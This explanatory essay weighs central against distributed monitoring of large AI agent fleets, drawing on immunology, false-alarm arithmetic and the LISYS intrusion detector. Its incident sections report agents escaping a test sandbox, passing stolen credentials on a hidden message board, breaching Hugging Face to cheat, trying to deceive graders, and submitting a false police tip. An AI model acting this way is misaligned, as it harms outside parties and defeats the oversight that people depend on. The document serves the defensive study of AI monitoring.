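# Decentralized self-monitoring for large fleets of AI agents

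## How immune systems detect trouble, and the arithmetic of false alarms

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages and calling other programs. A *fleet* is a large number of agents running at the same time for one operator, often as copies of the same model. People can read through what each of a dozen agents did, but an operator with many thousands needs some other way to notice when one of them deletes the wrong files, leaks a password or follows instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page.

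The hardware for very large fleets already exists or is on order. *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents on frontier models at once. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. These figures describe the capacity of the whole industry's chips, which may be far from what any one operator runs. For a single company, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, each defined as enough computing to match one person's working day, though one of the two methods behind that median gave a range of 2.4 to 24 million.

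### Central review and distributed detection

A *watcher* is any program or AI agent that judges the behavior of another. In *central review*, one system or team receives the records of all agents and decides what is suspicious. In *distributed detection*, many local watchers each judge what they can see, and may share alerts.

Accuracy alone is no reason to distribute monitoring. A central reviewer with unlimited time and every record the local watchers hold can repeat their calculations and reach the same verdicts. It can also compare agents with one another, which a watcher with a partial view cannot do. The best central rule is therefore at least as accurate as the best distributed rule, and often more accurate.

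Engineers who design sensor networks have long worked under this constraint. They usually connect scattered sensors to a *fusion center*, a computer that combines what the sensors send. *Multi-Sensor Sequential Change Detection with Unknown Change Propagation Pattern* (2017) states that a decentralized test can at most match its centralized counterpart. In that study, performance dropped significantly when the sensors could send only one bit at a time. With the same amount of communication, sensors did considerably better when they reported each time a running measure crossed a set level instead of on a fixed schedule. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) uses the centralized test as its benchmark, and its goal for a decentralized rule is at most to approach that benchmark in the limit.

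The case for distribution therefore has to rest on the advantages that the idealized reviewer has and a real one lacks. The classic one is access to all the data. In *Decentralized Multihypothesis Sequential Detection* (2010), the communication links cannot carry the raw data to the fusion center, so each sensor compresses its reading to a short message. With AI agents, reading the data is more likely to be the expensive part than sending it, since it costs money to run a reviewer that can follow long, technical transcripts on every one of them. A real reviewer may also be too slow. An agent can wipe a database in seconds, and a reviewer who reads the log an hour later cannot prevent the loss.

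Local context matters because logs are incomplete. A watcher on the same machine may see open files, memory use or half-finished changes that never enter the central record. A fleet with only one reviewer also loses all its oversight at once if that reviewer crashes, or if an attacker takes it over or learns its blind spot.

Most real designs fall between the two extremes. Local watchers may send summaries to a center that decides, or they may make their own decisions and send them to the center as votes to be counted. Some networks have no center. *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) compares networks with and without a fusion center and derives an upper bound on the detection performance lost without one.

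### What the immune system does

The vertebrate immune system detects infection without a central reviewer. No organ gathers reports from the whole body and decides what counts as an infection. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have built *artificial immune systems*, which are programs that borrow their detection or response methods from the vertebrate system. They borrow selectively, so readers need only a little biology to follow them.

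Most come from the adaptive immune system, which needs a few days to mobilize against a new infection and then responds faster the next time. Its main cells include T cells, some of which raise the alarm when they find a microbe, while others kill infected cells. Each T cell carries receptors of one shape, which bind to some protein fragments and not to others. As a T cell develops, it joins gene segments in a random combination to make its receptor, so the receptor isn't designed for a known microbe, and few or no other cells share it.

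The Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025) says more than 10<sup>15</sup> different receptors could arise this way. A person has far fewer, though *Diversity, Equality, and Inclusion in the naïve T Cell Receptor Repertoire* (Sodi, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) estimates at least 100 million distinct types among the T cells that have not yet met their target. That is still enough for some cells to bind to a virus new to humans. The Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025) gives the virus that caused the COVID-19 pandemic as an example.

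Because the receptors are random, some bind to the body's own tissue. T cells mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where cells display proteins that normally occur only in other tissues. T cells that bind strongly to these proteins die, a process immunologists call *negative selection*. The software version makes random detectors and discards those that match normal behavior. For a computer system, *self* is its normal behavior and *nonself* is everything else.

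For years immunologists believed that this test fully explained why the body tolerates itself, but it turned out to let some self-reactive T cells through. *CD8+ T cell self-tolerance permits responsiveness but limits tissue damage* mentions one group's proposal that up to 4% of the killer T cells outside the thymus are specific to the body's own proteins. Sodi and colleagues go further and find rather little evidence that the thymus removes all the T cells that could react to any given self-protein. Much of the early evidence came from mice in which every T cell carried the same receptor, which is very unlike the normal situation. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, since a maturing T cell stays in the thymus for a limited time, moves about at random, and may meet only 1% to 5% of the body's own protein fragments there. Many fragments from microbes also differ from the nearest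 self-fragment by a single amino acid, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

Software that learns normal behavior from examples has the same problem. Its designers can show it only some of what healthy agents do, so a harmless action missing from the examples will look foreign.

The body compensates for leaky selection with further checks. One is the *second signal*, which immunologists call costimulation. To start an attack, a T cell needs both its receptor to bind to the target and a separate signal from the cell that presents the target. Mark Jenkins and Ron Schwartz showed in 1987 that T cells whose receptors bind without this second signal become unresponsive, as the Nobel Prize background recounts. In computing, a second signal is a confirmation that must arrive before a detector's alarm leads to action.

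Another check is a class of cells that restrain other immune cells. Researchers who removed the thymus from mice three days after birth expected weak immune systems, but the mice developed a range of autoimmune diseases. Shimon Sakaguchi spent more than a decade looking for the reason, and in 1995 he and his colleagues reported an experiment that isolated it. They took T cells, removed the small group that carries a surface protein named CD25, and injected the rest into mice that had no thymus. The mice developed inflammation of the thyroid, stomach, joints and other organs. Mice that also received the CD25 cells soon enough afterward stayed healthy, so a defense of this kind evidently needs active restraint as well as good detectors. Biologists now call the protective cells regulatory T cells.

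Sodi and colleagues also discuss a *quorum*, in which T cells respond to a target only when enough of them react to it together. The thymus would then not need to remove every self-reactive cell, only enough that the remainder fall short of the quorum. How much of the body's tolerance depends on quorums and how much on regulatory cells is still an open question.

Some immunologists doubt that self versus nonself is the right distinction. In the 1990s Polly Matzinger proposed the danger model, in which the immune system responds to *danger signals*, meaning signs of damage or stress, rather than to unfamiliarity alone. Designers later built an algorithm on this idea too. The idea is clearly appealing for a fleet whose agents do new but harmless things every day.

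*Memory* is the faster and stronger response to a microbe that the body has encountered before. It happens because the T cells that recognized the microbe multiplied, and many of their descendants remain. Autoimmunity is when the immune system attacks healthy tissue. By extension, an *autoimmune failure* is when a defense harms healthy parts of its own system, such as when a watcher shuts down agents that were working properly.

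### The arithmetic of false alarms

Autoimmune failures are a likely outcome for any detector that looks for rare events, and the reason is arithmetical. Three quantities matter. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are in fact harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise one. If *b*, *d* and *f* stand for these in turn, Bayes' theorem gives the share of alarms that are real:

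share of alarms that are real = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator represents true alarms, and the denominator represents all alarms, true and false. When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so false alarms far outnumber true ones unless *f* is also tiny.

Take an operator whose fleet completes 100,000 runs a day, where a run is one agent's work on one task. Ten of the runs are harmful. The detector catches 95% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds respectable. Each day it raises 9 or 10 real alarms. It also flags 1% of 99,990 harmless runs, which is about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate must fall to about 1 in 10,000:

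| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 90% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps. If the detector caught all ten harmful runs and still flagged 1% of the harmless ones, the share of real alarms would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The choice of test data can greatly change how good a detector looks. On a test set in which half the runs are harmful, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. A published accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the share of harmful runs in the test data.

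Stefan Axelsson brought this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He considered a small office network that produced a million log records a day, and assumed two attempted break-ins a day that each left traces in ten records. He then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 70%, about 58% of alarms would be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, even a detector that missed nothing would produce a hundred false alarms for every two real ones, and Axelsson expected that people would by then have stopped caring about the alarms.

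That remark's claim about people has less evidence behind it than its mathematics. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms, and relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. If that holds for people who oversee AI agents, the target of 1 in 10,000 in the example above is too lenient.

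He then compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. The worst results came from anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual as suspect and includes the self and nonself methods. Signature detection, which looks for the marks of known attacks, did better, but in the largest of the tests its detection rate fell sharply when the attacks were new. The methods meant to catch unforeseen attacks therefore raised the most false alarms. The detectors he reviewed are long obsolete and his figure for break-ins was a guess, but the formula still applies, and a fleet of agents also has far more harmless events than harmful ones.

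The absence of an alarm is not very informative either. In the example, more than 99.99% of runs that raise no alarm are harmless. But the figure would be 99.99% even for a detector that never raised an alarm, because nearly all runs are harmless.

Spreading detection across several watchers can increase false alarms. Suppose that five watchers observe each run, and each has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless one. If any one of them can raise the alarm, false alarms grow from 1,000 to about 4,900 a day. Judging single actions instead of whole runs has the same effect. A harmless run of a hundred actions, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of setting off at least one, so it matters whether a false-positive rate is per action or per run.

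The extra watchers help a great deal if they are instead used to confirm alarms, so that an alarm leads to action only when a second, independent check with the same error rates agrees. This check corresponds to the second signal in immunology. It lowers the false-positive rate to 1% of 1%, which is the required 1 in 10,000, while the detection rate falls only from 95% to about 90%. The operator would see about 9 real alarms and 10 false ones each day. The second check can also be slow and resource-intensive, because it examines only the thousand or so runs that the first one flagged.

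This result holds only if the two checks make independent mistakes. If the second check repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 500 false alarms a day remain and fewer than 2% of alarms are real. When several watchers make mistakes on the same cases, known as *correlated errors*, adding watchers helps little. This is a particular concern in a fleet, where the watchers may be copies of one model.

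Another way to gather confirmation is to wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same dilemma, that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies to govern the response. But a harmful agent keeps working during any delay, which reduces the speed that was one of the reasons to put watchers close by.

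### Four questions for any design

A distributed design can do well on one of these counts and fail on another, so four questions are worth putting to each case.

A watcher may detect crashed machines, known attacks or new kinds of misbehavior, and success at detecting one is little evidence that it can detect the others. Judging how often it errs requires the false-positive rate, the unit that rate refers to and the base rate, but many published tests omit at least one of the three. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. One that adds a line to a report wastes a minute of someone's time, while one that stops an agent halfway through a database migration may do more harm than the fault it was meant to prevent.

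The remaining question is how well the design withstands an *adaptive attacker*, an opponent who changes behavior in response to the detector. If a detector keeps learning what is normal, a patient attacker can, as Axelsson notes, teach it to treat illegitimate activity as normal. The Nobel Prize account describes similar evasion in biology. Many microbes have evolved similarities to human cells that camouflage them, and tumors can attract large numbers of regulatory T cells, which then protect the tumor from attack as they do healthy tissue.

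## Central review of AI agents in 2026 and what it missed

AI companies use agents for much of their own work, including safety research and training new models, and oversee them mainly by central review. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement. A separate AI model, called a monitor, reads transcripts of the agents' actions and flags suspicious activity. People then judge whether the flagged activity is a real concern and decide how to respond. The monitoring is *offline* because it happens after the agent has acted.

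### What developers monitor, and how quickly

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, its monitors read this reasoning and the agent's actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security. Until that incident, the company had focused this monitoring on agents that write code for its staff. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. This kind of monitoring may be becoming less effective. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

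Some checks now run before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that flags models when they aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it, or unexpectedly gain internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This removes the delay of offline review, but a false alarm now ends a healthy task.

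The notes in *Reckless Agentic Behavior* list what Anthropic's offline monitoring found for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). Clearly dishonest behavior and unauthorized data transfers each appeared in fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million. The monitoring may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher, but these figures suggest that the earlier example's base rate of one harmful run in 10,000 was not unrealistically low. If two in a million completions were harmful, a detector that catches 95% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless ones would produce about 50 false alarms for every harmful case it caught.

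A central reviewer can still search hundreds of millions of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes Anthropic's search for models that had reached the open internet during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The size of the search weakens the argument that reading the records of a large fleet is impractical. But Anthropic was looking for one kind of event after the fact, which is easier than judging every transcript for every kind of harm as it arrives.

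### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, to see the most the models could do.

The agents were not supposed to have open internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory, and many of them used the same login. In May, during training runs, agents began leaving files on this server for one another. In one of the earliest notes, an agent asked any other agent that had a missing file to upload it. The files grew into a message board where agents exchanged requests, commands and stolen credentials. By May 26, agents had also found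 a flaw in the server that let them reach the internet through it.

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Reached the internet through the package server | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator rights on the server | A security tool flagged a scan of the network; responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
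| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | After an alert, responders found the intrusion and rebuilt the server; testing resumed on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert |
| July 19–20 | Broke into parts of OpenAI's own cloud systems | A security tool flagged unusual requests; staff linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach the next day |

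The agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test tasks and went there to cheat. They used login credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had the records needed to detect all this. It later used them to reconstruct the events, often to the minute, and searched the reasoning and actions from millions of earlier runs. Some agents had tried to erase or falsify their outputs to deceive the automatic graders, but OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use. The agents also described these attempts very explicitly in their reasoning. But OpenAI had not extended its routine chain-of-thought monitoring to most research workloads, so it was not regularly checking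 the most informative evidence.

Better detection alone might not have prevented the breach, because the June alert was correct and the people who investigated it even identified the message board. But when others investigated the server failure on July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Central review is supposed to bring scattered evidence together, but it did not connect these two investigations. The agents were also taking a hacking test, which probably made the breach harder to recognize because reviewers expect some hacking in such a test.

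The later delay was longer. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight UTC on July 8, and the next alert in OpenAI's timeline came more than eleven days later, at 12:03 on July 19. That alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not stop the agents immediately either. Over the next few hours they read 956 secrets from a store of passwords and keys, and they were still extending their access at 16:50.

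Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion by then and had announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The two companies connected their findings on July 20, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Neither company had enough evidence on its own to identify both the agents' owner and the victim.

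A local watcher on the package server could have raised an alarm early. The server only distributed software packages, so its normal behavior was much easier to describe than that of an agent solving hacking problems. On the evening of June 26, agents created two administrator accounts on it within half an hour of gaining administrator rights, and a few hours later they downloaded a plugin that would let them run commands. A monitoring program with no features specific to language models could have flagged a new administrator account that no employee had created. It might also have detected the first stray file, which agents wrote on April 20. But a single stray file is weak evidence, and the agents were using a login that OpenAI had given them.

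This watcher would have had trouble identifying which agent was responsible, because so many shared the login. It would also have run on the same server as the agents, so once they had administrator rights, they might have been able to disable or mislead it. The secrets they read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

The watcher's alarm might have changed nothing if it had gone to the people who let the test continue on June 27. A watcher with the authority to cut the server off could have stopped the agents that evening, but a false alarm could also have cut off every other research job that depended on the server.

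OpenAI has since changed the default response. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An ambiguous alarm like the one in June would therefore lead to a pause. The staff time required depends on the number of false alarms. If one harmless run in 10,000 triggered a page and each page took the full 30 minutes to check, a million runs would take 50 hours of urgent work.

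OpenAI also states that its current chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitor on a known case, after using that case to improve its searches, and the test does not show how many harmless runs the monitor would have flagged.

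### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic's best-known failure of 2026 was a false police tip that one of its models submitted through a web form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the company was running a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and contained a police form for tips, which the model filled in as if it were a witness.

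Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report that Anthropic published on October 9. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page gave no description of a suspect. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

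Anthropic's test logs contained the submission from the start, but the company did not find it until September 28, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Nobody at the police department had noticed it either, because the notification had gone to the department's spam folder. The police did not pass the tip on for investigation, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

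The same October report describes models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behavior.

A local watcher would have had enough information to detect the false tip without comparing agents, because the page, the form and the invented statement were all in one agent's browser. Speed also mattered because nobody could withdraw the tip once the model had submitted it.

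Whether the watcher would have recognized the problem depends on its rule. If it had checked only for violations of the written instructions, it might have let the tip through, because the instructions allowed forms. If it had learned what was normal from earlier runs, almost everything in this test would still have been new, because the test used random pages and invented tasks. Anthropic's real-time classifier is described as looking for escapes and unexpected internet access, but this agent was meant to have internet access. Requiring approval for every form addressed to an outside organization would have caught the tip, but it would also have held up every harmless form.

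Another AI model could have read the statement and checked whether the agent had any basis for it. Current models seem easily capable of this check, and it needs to run only when an agent is about to send something outside the company. It would probably have helped more than a more powerful reviewer reading the log in September.

### What a developer would have to prove

Both incidents became public partly because the companies published their own accounts. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for *scheming*, or covertly working against their developers, wants outsiders to check monitoring before something goes wrong. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies and try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

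*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, November 2026) applies this method to the monitors of internal agents. It proposes six claims for a developer to defend, including claims about coverage, capability and trust.

The *coverage* claim is that monitors are in place wherever the company uses agents internally. OpenAI could not have defended this claim in early July, when its chain-of-thought monitoring left out most research workloads. An evaluator could have discovered the gap by comparing a list of workloads with a list of monitors, without any theory of how models misbehave. Of the three claims, coverage is the easiest to check, and its failure mattered most in the Hugging Face case.

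*Capability* means that if a rogue internal deployment occurred (roughly, agents running inside the company but outside its control), the monitors would detect it. Real cases are too rare to measure this directly, so an evaluator would have to stage some. As worded, the claim sets no limit on false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every run would satisfy it. A useful version would include a false-positive rate and its unit.

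*Trust* means that the company can rely on the monitors. Monika_j and Hobbhahn point out that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it watches.

These three claims are about whether anyone would notice misbehavior, and the post deliberately leaves out sandboxes and other ways to contain it. A company could satisfy all three and still make the same decision OpenAI's responders made in June.

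### Patterns that appear only across the fleet

The false tip was visible in a single run. Other problems are nearly invisible in a single run, and they are the best argument for keeping central review. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes a hypothetical scenario with 45 customer-service agents, in which the harmful pattern appears only when someone compares the agents. The scenario is part of a catalog of threats that began with about 1,700 candidates produced by a generative AI model. A specialist then reviewed the candidates for plausibility.

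An invented example with the same number of agents shows that the statistics behind the argument are sound. Suppose each agent grants refunds every day, and its daily total has a standard deviation of σ. An outsider finds a phrasing that makes every agent slightly more generous, which raises each agent's daily total by half of σ. Each agent has its own watcher, which raises an alarm when the total reaches a level seen on only 1% of normal days.

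A single watcher would detect the change on about 3% of days, because a change of half a standard deviation is well within ordinary variation. With 45 watchers, at least one would raise an alarm on about 79% of days. But at least one would also raise an alarm on 36% of days when nothing is wrong, so an alarm is weak evidence of a change.

The average of all 45 agents is much steadier than any one agent's figure. If the agents vary independently, the standard deviation of an average over *n* agents is

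σ / √*n*

For 45 agents, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.15σ. A rise of 0.5σ is more than three times that, so a test on the average with the same 1% false-positive rate detects it on about 85% of days.

The 85% detection rate also assumes that the agents' figures vary independently. A holiday or a faulty product can raise refunds for every agent at once. If the correlation between any two agents' figures is only 0.1, the standard deviation of the average rises to 0.35σ and the detection rate falls to about 19%. A center does better if it also has data that help explain the shared change, such as sales figures for the faulty product.

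Comparison does not require the center to read every transcript. In the refund example, each watcher has to send only one number a day, and a fleet could combine these numbers without giving any one system full access to the records. But someone has to know beforehand which number to collect.

In the ExploitGym case, OpenAI found afterward that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. A task in the group was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear on the board as a task outside it. This is strong evidence that tasks the models could not solve were driving the misbehavior, and a monitor following one agent on one task could not have found this pattern. Anthropic found a similar clue when it searched its transcripts, since all four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. Both companies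 had kept the full records, so they could go back to them with a question they had not thought of earlier.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looks for such connections while the agents are still working. It represents a group of agents as a graph, with agents and tools as points and the messages and calls between them as lines. Before a run, the graph contains every interaction the system's design allows. During the run, the monitor adds what happens and examines it at three levels: each agent or tool, each interaction, and each path through several of them. An AI model then interprets the result and can send an alert, rewrite a message or otherwise intervene.

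A monitor that watches only one agent would miss how the actions of several agents connect. One agent may properly read an email, another may properly open a file the email mentions, and a third may properly send a reply. A monitor has to see the whole sequence to detect that a stranger's email caused the company to send out a private file.

He and colleagues tried the method on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. They report that it detected unauthorized tool use, manipulation through planted instructions, and collusion between agents. Two case studies can show that a method works on particular faults, but they cannot establish that its false-positive rate is low enough for a large fleet. Each system is also a small team with a shared task, whereas most agents in a large fleet may never exchange a message. Comparing thousands of separate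 runs, as in the refund example, is a different problem from following one task through a team.

The design also assumes that attackers cannot compromise the monitor, whose privileged access to the records and state of the whole system makes it an attractive target. An operator cannot take this assumption for granted, because OpenAI's agents obtained the credentials of security sensors while only trying to improve a test score.

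## LISYS: computers on a network guarding each other with random detectors

Computer scientists at the University of New Mexico built LISYS (Lightweight Intrusion detection SYStem) in the late 1990s. Every computer on a local network monitors the traffic with its own set of random detectors, independently of the others. Unlike the graph-based design by He and colleagues, LISYS has no monitor that needs privileged access to everything it watches. Hofmeyr and Forrest's *Architecture for an Artificial Immune System* presents LISYS as one application of ARTIS, a general design for artificial immune systems.

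### From connections to strings of bits

LISYS monitors only the opening of connections between computers. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most email and web traffic, a connection begins with a short message called a SYN packet. LISYS extracts the addresses of the two computers from this packet, along with the port number, which indicates the requested service. It ignores everything the computers send each other afterward.

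It then packs these facts into a 49-bit string. Glickman, Balthrop and Forrest (2003) give the layout in *A Machine Learning Evaluation of an Artificial Immune System*: 8 bits for the computer inside the network, 32 for the other computer, 1 for the direction and 8 for the service. Self is the set of strings that occur often on the network, and nonself is every other string.

A detector is also a string of 49 bits. It matches a connection if the two strings agree on at least *r* bits in a row, in the same positions. For example, with eight-bit strings and *r* = 4, the detector 10010001 matches 10110000 because they agree from the fourth bit to the seventh. It does not match 10110010, because their longest run of agreement is three bits. LISYS uses *r* = 12, so a single detector matches roughly one in 200 possible strings. A few thousand detectors can therefore cover a large part of the more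 than 500 trillion possible strings.

### The life of a detector

LISYS makes a detector by choosing 49 random bits. The detector then trains for four days, and if it matches any connection in that time, LISYS deletes it and makes another. This is negative selection, but with no central training site like the thymus. Each computer trains its own detectors on live traffic, because a single site would be a single point of failure. Live traffic may include attacks, and LISYS also deletes any detector that matches one during training, so the design depends on attacks being rare.

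A detector that survives training raises an alarm only when its match count reaches an *activation threshold* of ten, and the count falls by about one a day. Attacks often produce a burst of similar connections, while harmless unusual connections arrive slowly, so the threshold filters out many false alarms. Attacks that come from many places at once don't give any single detector enough matches to raise an alarm. To catch these, LISYS temporarily lowers the threshold when several detectors on one computer start to match, and it does so for all of them.

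When a detector reaches its threshold, it sends an alarm to a human operator, who has one day to supply the second signal by confirming that the connection is abnormal. If the operator doesn't, LISYS treats the alarm as false and deletes the detector.

This spares the operator any work on false alarms, but LISYS cannot distinguish an operator who judged an alarm to be false from one who was on vacation or had stopped reading alarms. If the operator were absent, LISYS would delete the detectors that had found something. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts has the opposite default, a pause if nobody responds.

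Hofmeyr and Forrest call their version of the second signal crude and would prefer other parts of the system to supply it, such as a program that detects damage to a computer. Designers of danger-signal systems later developed that idea. In CDIS, a related system, other detectors provide the confirmation.

If the operator does confirm the alarm, the detectors that responded to the connection compete, and those with the closest match become memory detectors. A memory detector needs only one match to raise an alarm, and it no longer expires with age. In one experiment with 1,000 unfamiliar connections between computers inside the network, LISYS detected 25% the first time and 75% when they recurred 20 days later. The full ARTIS design also copies memory detectors to other computers, but LISYS does not.

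All other detectors die at random, after 14 days on average, and new ones replace them. The turnover lets LISYS adapt when normal traffic changes. It also moves the gaps in coverage, so an attacker who finds one cannot rely on it for long. But LISYS will come to treat any activity that continues for weeks as normal, because each new detector that matches it dies in training. OpenAI's agents used their message board from spring into July. A system like LISYS might have raised an alarm at the start, but if nobody had confirmed the alarm, the system would have learned to accept the traffic.

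### Why negative detectors need no center

Because the detectors match abnormal connections, one match on one computer is enough to raise an alarm. Listing the normal connections and flagging everything else would be simpler and works on one computer, but the list is awkward to distribute. If each computer holds only part of it, none of them can determine whether an unfamiliar connection is abnormal or on another computer's part, so they all have to communicate before any of them can raise an alarm.

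The two designs also fail differently when a computer goes down. Glickman and colleagues point out that losing a computer that holds part of the normal list would probably cause more false alarms, because its share of normal traffic would now look foreign. If a LISYS computer goes down, the network misses some attacks that it would have caught. They prefer missed attacks to false alarms, partly because the base rate of attacks is so low. In *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, Hofmeyr (1999) claims more generally that a scalable distributed detector that requires communication is always less robust than one that does not.

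The disadvantage is that no computer checks with another before it raises an alarm. With 50 computers each able to raise an alarm alone, false alarms add up, as they did with the five watchers in the earlier example. Luther, Bye and colleagues (2007), in *A Cooperative AIS Framework for Intrusion Detection*, gave up this independence to reduce false alarms. Their immune-inspired agents exchange detectors and status reports directly with one another. The evidence comes from two example scenarios in a simulator.

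LISYS also benefited from running on a broadcast network, where every computer receives every packet, so 50 sets of detectors examined the same traffic. On the switched networks that were already replacing broadcast networks, a computer receives only the packets addressed to it, and Hofmeyr and Forrest expected LISYS to lose many of its advantages there. A watcher that can observe only its own AI agent has much the same limitation.

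### Different blind spots on different machines

Some abnormal strings, called *holes*, are impossible to detect, however many random detectors LISYS makes. Stibor, Timmis and Eckert give an example with four bits and *r* = 3 in *On Permutation Masks in Hamming Negative Selection*. Suppose the only normal strings are 0001 and 1000. A detector can match the abnormal string 1001 only if the detector begins with 100 or ends with 001. But any detector that begins with 100 also matches the normal string 1000, and any that ends with 001 also matches the normal string 0001, so LISYS would discard it in training.

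Hofmeyr and Forrest addressed this by having each computer rearrange the bits in its own random way before matching. Suppose one computer puts the third bit first, followed by the first, fourth and second. The normal strings become 0010 and 0100, and the abnormal 1001 becomes 0110. The detector 0111 now matches the abnormal string but neither normal one. An attack that falls into a hole on one computer may therefore be detectable on another.

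The evidence that using different arrangements helps is mixed. Hofmeyr and Forrest found that it improved detection by up to a factor of three when abnormal strings resembled normal ones. Glickman and colleagues gave all 50 computers the same arrangement and saw no significant change in the average detection rate or the average number of false alarms. The results did vary less between runs when the arrangements differed, with a standard deviation of 3.87 false alarms per day, compared with 5.34 when all the computers shared one.

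Stibor and colleagues object that holes are also useful. Training never includes every harmless connection, and a hole next to the normal strings lets similar harmless ones pass without an alarm. Ideally, all holes would be next to normal strings. When Stibor and colleagues randomly rearranged the bits in two artificial data sets, the holes scattered across the whole space, including regions far from any normal data. In some cases there were also many more holes.

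They studied one arrangement at a time, whereas in LISYS only one of the 50 computers has to detect an attack, so scattered holes on one computer may do little harm to detection. But a new harmless connection also raises an alarm if any computer has an active detector for it, so diversity can remove useful holes along with dangerous ones.

Diversity may also limit the harm from a weakness in one watcher. If all the watchers are identical, an attacker who finds a weakness in one can use it against all of them, as Hofmeyr and Forrest note about the intrusion detectors of their day. The same applies to watchers that are copies of one language model. The LISYS tests did not measure this benefit, because nobody had designed the recorded attacks with knowledge of the detectors.

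### What LISYS caught

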